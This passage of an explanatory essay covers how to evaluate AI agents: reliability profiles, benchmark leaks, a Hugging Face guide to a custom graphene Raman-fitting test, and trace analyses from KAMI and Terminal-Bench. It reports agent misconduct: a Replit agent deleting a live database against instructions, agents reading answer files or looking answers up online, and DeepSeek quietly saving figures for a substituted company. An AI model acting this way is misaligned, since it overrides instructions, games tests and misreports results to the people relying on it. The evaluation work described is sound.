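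A second objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who asks for ideas doesn't want the same list every time, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that a higher score isn't always better, that users should interpret the profile according to the agent's purpose, and that they can change the weights or leave out any measure that doesn't suit their work. This is a good defence of the twelve separate measures, but it undermines the dashboard's ranking of agents by a single overall score with fixed weights.

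### Safety and the overall average

The overall score leaves out safety because the worst failures are rare and an average would hide them. An agent might behave well 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the other 1%. Rabanser and colleagues want companies to treat safety as a hard limit, so that good scores elsewhere can't make up for unsafe behavior.

The safety score has the same weakness, however, because it multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of runs scores 0.99, and so does one that breaks a minor rule in 4% of runs, since minor violations have a weight of 0.25. A hard limit on the safety score therefore couldn't distinguish them. Limiting the number of severe violations would, but checking that limit would take far more than 78 runs. By the 3/*n* rule, an agent with no severe violations in 78 runs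 could still have a true rate of nearly 4%.

The weights also make harm look milder than the judge model rated it. GPT-4o scores each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe 3.5 to 5.5 as medium and 6 to 8 as high. But the formula counts scores from 1.5 to 5.5 as low and scores above 5.5, up to 8, as medium. An error that exposes personal data, which the instructions put in the high range, therefore gets only half of the maximum weight. The PREreview reviewer raises the more basic problem that nobody has established how reliable the judge is.

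The paper also claims that its measures could have given early warning of well-known failures. In one, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Tests of severity and reworded instructions might have caught the problem, but the paper matches measures to failures in hindsight. Nobody had run the tests on the agent beforehand, and an ordinary set of tasks might never have led it to delete anything.

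Even without safety, the overall average hides much of the detail that the profile is meant to show. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and another model both have an overall score of 0.79. GPT-5.5 is better at rating its confidence (0.80 against 0.68), while the other model is more consistent (0.68 against 0.61) and keeps its full accuracy in all three robustness tests. A company choosing between them would need to look at those separate scores. It would also need to look at accuracy, which is 62.8% for GPT-5.5 and 34.4% for the other model, because the average doesn't directly include it.

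The equal weights also make some measures count more than others. Outcome consistency is one of three parts of one of three dimensions, so it makes up a ninth of the overall score, while the agent's own confidence rating makes up a third. If GPT-5.5 had the same result in every run of each GAIA question, its overall score would rise only from 0.79 to 0.83. The reviewer asks for guidance on choosing weights for different kinds of work and for a check of whether the measures overlap. The link between accuracy and the Brier score suggests this check would be worthwhile.

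A high average reliability doesn't mean that an agent solves many tasks. In an extreme case, an agent could solve the same one of 26 tasks every time, in the same way and under all conditions, do nothing on the other 25, and correctly report no confidence in those. Its overall reliability would be 1 and its accuracy 4%.

Rabanser and colleagues tell readers to look at the individual measures, and the dashboard publishes them all next to accuracy, so the profile shows more than a success rate alone. They also suggest that a company set minimum scores that an agent must reach before it moves from trials to real work. A minimum for each measure suits the profile better than one for the average, because an agent then can't make up for erratic refunds by handling timeouts well. An agent whose work a person checks could have lower minimums than one that acts alone.

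### Tasks that change between runs

Rabanser and colleagues first recommend replacing fixed benchmarks with generated ones whose settings a tester can vary. The tester could rename fields, reorder a tool's replies, raise the rate of faults, or repeat the tests months later with updated tools. The researchers note that this would also make it harder for agents to look up answers online.

The Princeton researchers found three leaks in the GAIA harness and fixed them for the final version. The folder the agent could read contained a file with each task's correct answer. The paths of attached files included the benchmark's name, which revealed to the agent which test it was taking. In many runs, the agent also went straight to a website with a copy of GAIA and looked up the answers.

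Leaks like these distort measures of reliability as well as accuracy. An agent that finds the answer file every time will look accurate and consistent, and its confidence will be justified. An agent that finds the file only sometimes may look inconsistent at research because its results depend on whether it found the file.

Contamination in training can also look like a lack of robustness. Suppose a model can solve half of a benchmark's tasks without memorized answers, but memorization raises its score on the original wording to 62%. If it can't recall those answers when the tasks are reworded, its score falls to 50% and its prompt robustness is 50/62 = 0.81. A tester might conclude that the model is sensitive to wording, although its real ability hasn't changed. If the model still recalls the answers, the ratio stays at 1 and the leak goes unnoticed. Rewording can't distinguish contamination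 from sensitivity to wording, because the answers stay the same. New data with new answers, of the kind KAMI generates, would remove the effect of memorization from both scores.

Generated versions can differ in difficulty, so a tester would have to compare reworded or disrupted runs with normal runs of the same version. Otherwise, the tester could mistake the effect of a harder version for a lack of robustness.

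## A spectrum-fitting task: assessment built for one kind of work

The Princeton profile covers airline service and research questions, so a physics lab that wants to know whether an agent will analyse its measurements correctly has to build its own test. On 23 November 2026, Hugging Face published a guide by Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman to building one. They take a public task from Terminal-Bench and rebuild it in eight steps for an imaginary lab that studies graphene. The resulting test is tiny, but checking it before use exposed a loophole in the grading, and reading the traces showed that most of one model's failures had little to do with bad fits.

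### Fitting a graphene spectrum

Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In Raman spectroscopy, a physicist shines a laser on a sample and measures the small part of the light that comes back with a different colour because it has exchanged energy with the vibrating atoms. The spectrum is a graph of that light's brightness against the size of the colour change. Graphene's spectrum always has a peak called G, which comes from the stretching of carbon bonds. Another peak, D, appears when the sheet has defects, so physicists divide the height of D by the height of G to estimate how damaged a sample is.

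To measure the peaks properly, software fits a curve to the data. A common shape for a single peak is

brightness = *b* + *A* / (1 + ((*x* − *x*₀) / *w*)²)

Here *x* is the position along the graph, *b* is the background light, *A* is the peak's height above the background, *x*₀ is the peak's centre, and *w* is half its width at half its height. The software adjusts these values until the curve is as close as possible to the measured points.

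The imaginary lab wants an agent to fit the peaks in graphene spectra, so it needs to test that claim, which is much narrower than a claim about scientific work in general. Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, covers a broader range, with 70 tasks from researchers' own work in fields from biology to engineering. The best agent in its first release, Claude Opus 5, solved 30% of them, but a lab can't tell from that figure whether the agent could fit its spectra.

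Ghosh and colleagues advise builders to reuse public tasks and tools and save their effort for subject knowledge and checking. According to *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드*, the Korean summary of the guide, each task has a file of instructions and runs in a fixed software environment. The model works through the Terminus-2 harness, and a test script then grades the environment's final state or the saved output. A separate open-source program, Harbor, starts the runs and collects the scores and traces. Ghosh and colleagues count Terminus-2 as part of the system under test and Harbor as part of the measuring equipment. A lab that plans to use a different harness should therefore test the model with that harness.

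### The right ratio without a fit

The guide tells builders to test the evaluation itself before running any models. Like the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, it has them run a reference solution to confirm that the task is solvable.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried a shortcut script that read the peak heights without fitting the peaks. It got the expected defect ratio on all eight tasks, so a verifier that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. They added checks on the fitted values for each peak, which blocked the shortcut.

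Reading heights without subtracting the background could work. Suppose D rises 40 units above the background and G rises 100, so the true ratio is 0.40. If the background is 5 units everywhere, the script reads 45 and 105 and gets 0.43, which would pass if the verifier allowed an error of 10%. A ratio can also hide mistakes, because a script that reads both heights 20% too low still gets exactly 0.40.

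Running a do-nothing agent as a control would have exposed τ-bench's fault but not this loophole, because such an agent produces no ratio. Writing a useful shortcut requires knowing the subject well enough to guess how someone would do a lazy but plausible analysis.

Whether the shortcut should fail depends on the claim. Reading the heights is good enough if the lab needs only the ratio and its spectra are as simple as these, but it may not be on real spectra. If the background in the example were 30 units under D and 10 under G, the script would read 70 and 110 and get 0.64, making the sample look far more damaged than it is. The lab could also add spectra with an uneven background to expose the shortcut and show how much the missing fit matters.

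The new checks on peak width could reject a sensible fit if the instructions don't say which curve to use. Physicists use more than one type of curve for Raman peaks, and different curves can give different widths for the same data. SWE-bench's tests similarly rejected working code because it used an unexpected function name.

### Eleven missing files

The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 runs. In 11 it left no result file, and in the other two the fit was wrong. The score did not distinguish between these two kinds of failure, but Ghosh and colleagues found the difference in the traces.

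The model attempted each of the eight tasks three times and succeeded in 11 of the 24 runs, a score of 46%. But it saved a result in only 13 runs, and 11 of those results (85%) were right. The first thing to find out was why the other files were missing, but someone who had only the score might have looked for a model that was better at physics. A verifier could report "no file" and "wrong fit" separately, so that people would have fewer traces to read. They would still need the trace to learn whether the model ran out of time, saved the file in the wrong place or stopped without saving anything.

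The two failures also have different consequences. Software can detect a missing file without knowing the right answer and start the agent again. Suppose the lab allows up to three attempts per spectrum and the chance of a missing file is 11/24 each time. The agent would then deliver a result for about 90% of spectra. If the model were no better at fitting, 76% of all spectra would have a correct result, up from 46%. Wrong results would also rise, from 8% to 14%, because more spectra would get a result. A lab that looked only at the success rate would miss this increase in bad measurements.

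### What eight spectra can support

A program generated the synthetic spectra from chosen values, so the verifier can compare each fit with the true answer, and no physicist has to fit the spectra first. However, the program adds only the complications its author thought of, and a real instrument may produce others.

The companion post *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) lists reporting uncertainty among the guide's subjects. The uncertainty is large for this task. If differences between spectra and between runs each account for half the variance in results, the formula used earlier for τ-bench gives gpt-oss-120b's score of 46% a standard error of 14 points. Two of 13 delivered results were wrong, but the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 45%, and even that range is too narrow because several runs share a spectrum.

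Ghosh and colleagues compared six models on this set on 18 November 2026. Under the same assumption about the variance, two models with similar scores would have to differ by about 20 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, even on these same eight spectra. To show a difference on spectra in general, the gap would have to be larger. The guide calls the eight tasks a development set, and they suit that purpose. They exposed a loophole and a common failure, either of which a single example can reveal, but there are too few of them to choose between two good models or to show that an agent rarely makes mistakes. An agent that passed all 24 runs could still fail on almost a third of spectra of this kind.

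More synthetic spectra would be easy to generate. To show that fewer than 1% of fits are wrong, the lab would need about 300 different spectra with no wrong fits.

### What to publish and what to protect

The guide sorts the task, environment, verifier, traces and results into what to publish and what to protect, and ends with a six-item pre-release checklist. In general, it advises builders who keep their test questions private to still publish the harness, the grading method and the reasons for the task's design. Hugging Face's business includes hosting such material, so the advice serves its interests, but the argument for outside scrutiny is sound. The Korean summary cites a finding that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have a score from only one source. Artificial Analysis said in October 2026 that private tests or withheld answers made up 60% of its Intelligence Index.

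Traces are harder to classify than the other parts. They are the best evidence of why runs failed, but they also contain the task and often the answer. Hugging Face's *Is it agentic enough?* (2026), a report on an earlier test, warns that traces can also include prompts and local file paths. A lab could publish the traces from a few spectra and keep the rest private.

Publishing this development set does little harm, because anyone can generate new spectra with new answers. A lab with unpublished measurements has more to protect, especially when testing a closed model on the developer's servers. Google DeepMind has tried what it calls double-blind evaluation, in which a secure computing environment hides the test prompts from the model's owner and the model's weights from the tester. That would address the risk that SWE-Bench Pro's private tasks leak whenever Scale tests a closed model, but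 it would not show whether those tasks are any good.

### Nine hundred traces from KAMI

Ghosh and colleagues had 13 failures by gpt-oss-120b to sort. At the end of 2025, Roig, who works at Kamiwaza, had analysed 900 traces by hand in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* The traces came from KAMI, the benchmark that generates new office data for each run. Roig chose three models with very different overall scores: Granite 4 Small (58.5%), Llama 4 Maverick (74.6%) and DeepSeek V3.1 (92.2%). He randomly sampled 30 runs per model from each of ten of the 19 question templates. He worked out the fault categories as he read, so another reader might have divided the faults differently.

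| Recurring failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Acting before checking | Granite queried a database with guessed table names instead of looking them up |
| Replacing something that is missing | DeepSeek couldn't find a company and used a similarly named one |
| Distraction by irrelevant data | DeepSeek multiplied order values by a price from a table it didn't need |
| Breaking down under load or after errors | Granite left out a closing brace and failed 19 times to correct it |

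DeepSeek sometimes substituted one company for another, a failure that its success rate didn't show. This happened on KAMI's six-question database template, where some questions are about a company that isn't in the database. In some runs, DeepSeek searched for the company, found that it was missing, chose another with a similar name, and saved that company's figures. It often mentioned the switch in its reasoning, but the number in the result file looked ordinary. In other runs, it dropped the company from the query and counted everyone's orders.

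DeepSeek solved this template in only 52.9% of its runs. But the template is one of 19, so raising that figure to 100% would add only 2.5 points to the overall score. A buyer who saw only DeepSeek's overall score of 92.2% would have no reason to suspect the problem, and even the template's score would not reveal the cause. Some failures had a different cause, such as a guess at how the database spelled a region. Roig doesn't say how many failures each cause produced.

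Roig reports that DeepSeek's success rate rose to 87.5% when the instructions told the agent to look at the database's structure first and to answer zero for a missing company. Its worst pass with this hint was better than its best without it. Roig says that confusion over missing companies almost disappeared, and that most of the remaining failures involved missing status values, which the hint hadn't covered. The hint gave two instructions at once, so the scores alone don't show how much each helped. Similar changes had lowered a Qwen model's score in Roig's first KAMI study, so a fix that works for one model needs testing on others.

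Roig blames the substitution on training that rewards models for being helpful. That is plausible, but the traces show only what the model did, not why. The expected answer is also debatable, because a company with no orders is different from a company that doesn't exist. An office might prefer an agent that stops and reports the missing name, but KAMI's verifier would mark that as a failure.

The scores also didn't show that a better model could share a weaker one's fault. DeepSeek failed 10 of 30 runs on a question about sales revenue, every time because it used the irrelevant price table. Granite, which had a far lower overall score, made the same mistake in some of its runs. A company that had this problem with Granite could pay for the larger model and still have the problem. Removing the unneeded tables might be cheaper and work better.

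### From the cause to a decision

Traces can also show that a lower score doesn't mean a less capable model. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points below the older GPT-5 Codex in the same harness. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) reports a gap of 11.4 points when the test was repeated. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one led by 7 points.

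That last comparison leaves out the tasks that took either model longest, so we can't tell from it which would do better on them with more time. Running both with a longer limit would test this directly. But a user could already use the traces to choose between the models, since the better choice depends on the time available.

Hugging Face used the same approach to decide whether to change its own software. It had written a new command and instructions to help agents use `transformers`, its library for running AI models. The change saved large models time, but the smaller Qwen3-14B got 67% of tasks right with only the library installed and 43% with the new instructions. In 39 of its 56 runs with the instructions, the model either tried to call the command as a built-in tool that didn't exist or decided it couldn't do the task.

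The mistake appeared in 24 of the 56 runs (43%), so at least seven runs with it must still have passed. The verifier only checked whether the answer contained the expected text, and the model may have recovered or guessed. Even so, the traces gave Hugging Face a specific problem to fix, which the 24-point drop alone would not have done. They also showed that the change needed testing on small models as well as large ones.

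A user who knows the kinds of failure can also set a separate limit for each. DeepSeek failed three of its 30 runs on one text-copying template because it left out the full stop at the end of each line. KAMI scores that the same as reporting the wrong company's orders, but few offices would consider the two errors equally serious.

The graphene lab could weigh failures by the time they waste. Suppose a missing file wastes two minutes and a wrong measurement wastes three hours before someone finds it. Agents A and B both succeed on 80% of spectra. Agent A leaves no file for 19% and gets 1% wrong, while agent B leaves no file for 5% and gets 15% wrong. Over 100 spectra, the lab would lose about 3.6 hours to A's failures and about 45 to B's. It could therefore accept many missing files and still insist on very few wrong fits.

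Enforcing a limit on one serious error requires a verifier that catches it. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench and found 11 in which the agent made a forbidden change to the database. A judge model marked 10 or 11 of them as acceptable, depending on what information it was given, and a stronger judge passed six. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether a change was due with whether one was made. The rule could hardly miss a change where none was due, but it can't tell whether a permitted change had the right contents. A company can add such a rule for the errors it fears most and use broader grading for everything else.

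### What a test of one's own costs

The main requirement is time from people who know the work. If each of Roig's 900 traces took ten minutes to read, reading them all took 150 hours. AI tools can speed this up, and Transluce says its own product, Docent, found the timeout problem in under an hour. Someone still has to decide which failures matter. In *Claude's new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) describes trying Anthropic's evaluation-building software on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. The software suggested several possible failures and prompted him to pick one to test for before he had read the conversations. He accepted its recommendation to test the rules for transferring calls, without knowing whether the assistant ever broke them. He advises reading the data first.

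Some of this work is useful again when a new model comes out. Anthropic, which sells the models, says that teams with their own evaluations can upgrade in days, while others face weeks of testing. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because the lab can run the same spectra through the new model and check for the same kinds of failure.

Adding the checks on each peak changed what counts as success, so scores on the new test can't be compared with scores on Terminal-Bench's version. They are also hard to compare with other labs' results, because another lab might allow larger errors or use noisier spectra. Its 80% could represent better work than the first lab's 90%. A public aggregate score is more useful for narrowing dozens of models down to a few, because no lab has time to test them all. The lab can then use its own test to choose among those few.

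A small private set is also easy to overfit, even if no model trains on it. Suppose the lab writes ten versions of its instructions and tries each once on the eight spectra. If every version has a 50% chance on every spectrum, there is a 79% chance that at least one will solve six or more. The lab would probably keep that version and expect it to succeed at least 75% of the time.

The lab could easily correct that estimate with a new batch of synthetic spectra, but these wouldn't show whether the instructions had come to depend on the generator's smooth backgrounds or tidy peaks. To find that out, the lab needs real spectra that its physicists have fitted themselves and kept out of development. Once the lab has used those spectra to choose between versions, it needs new ones for the next final test.
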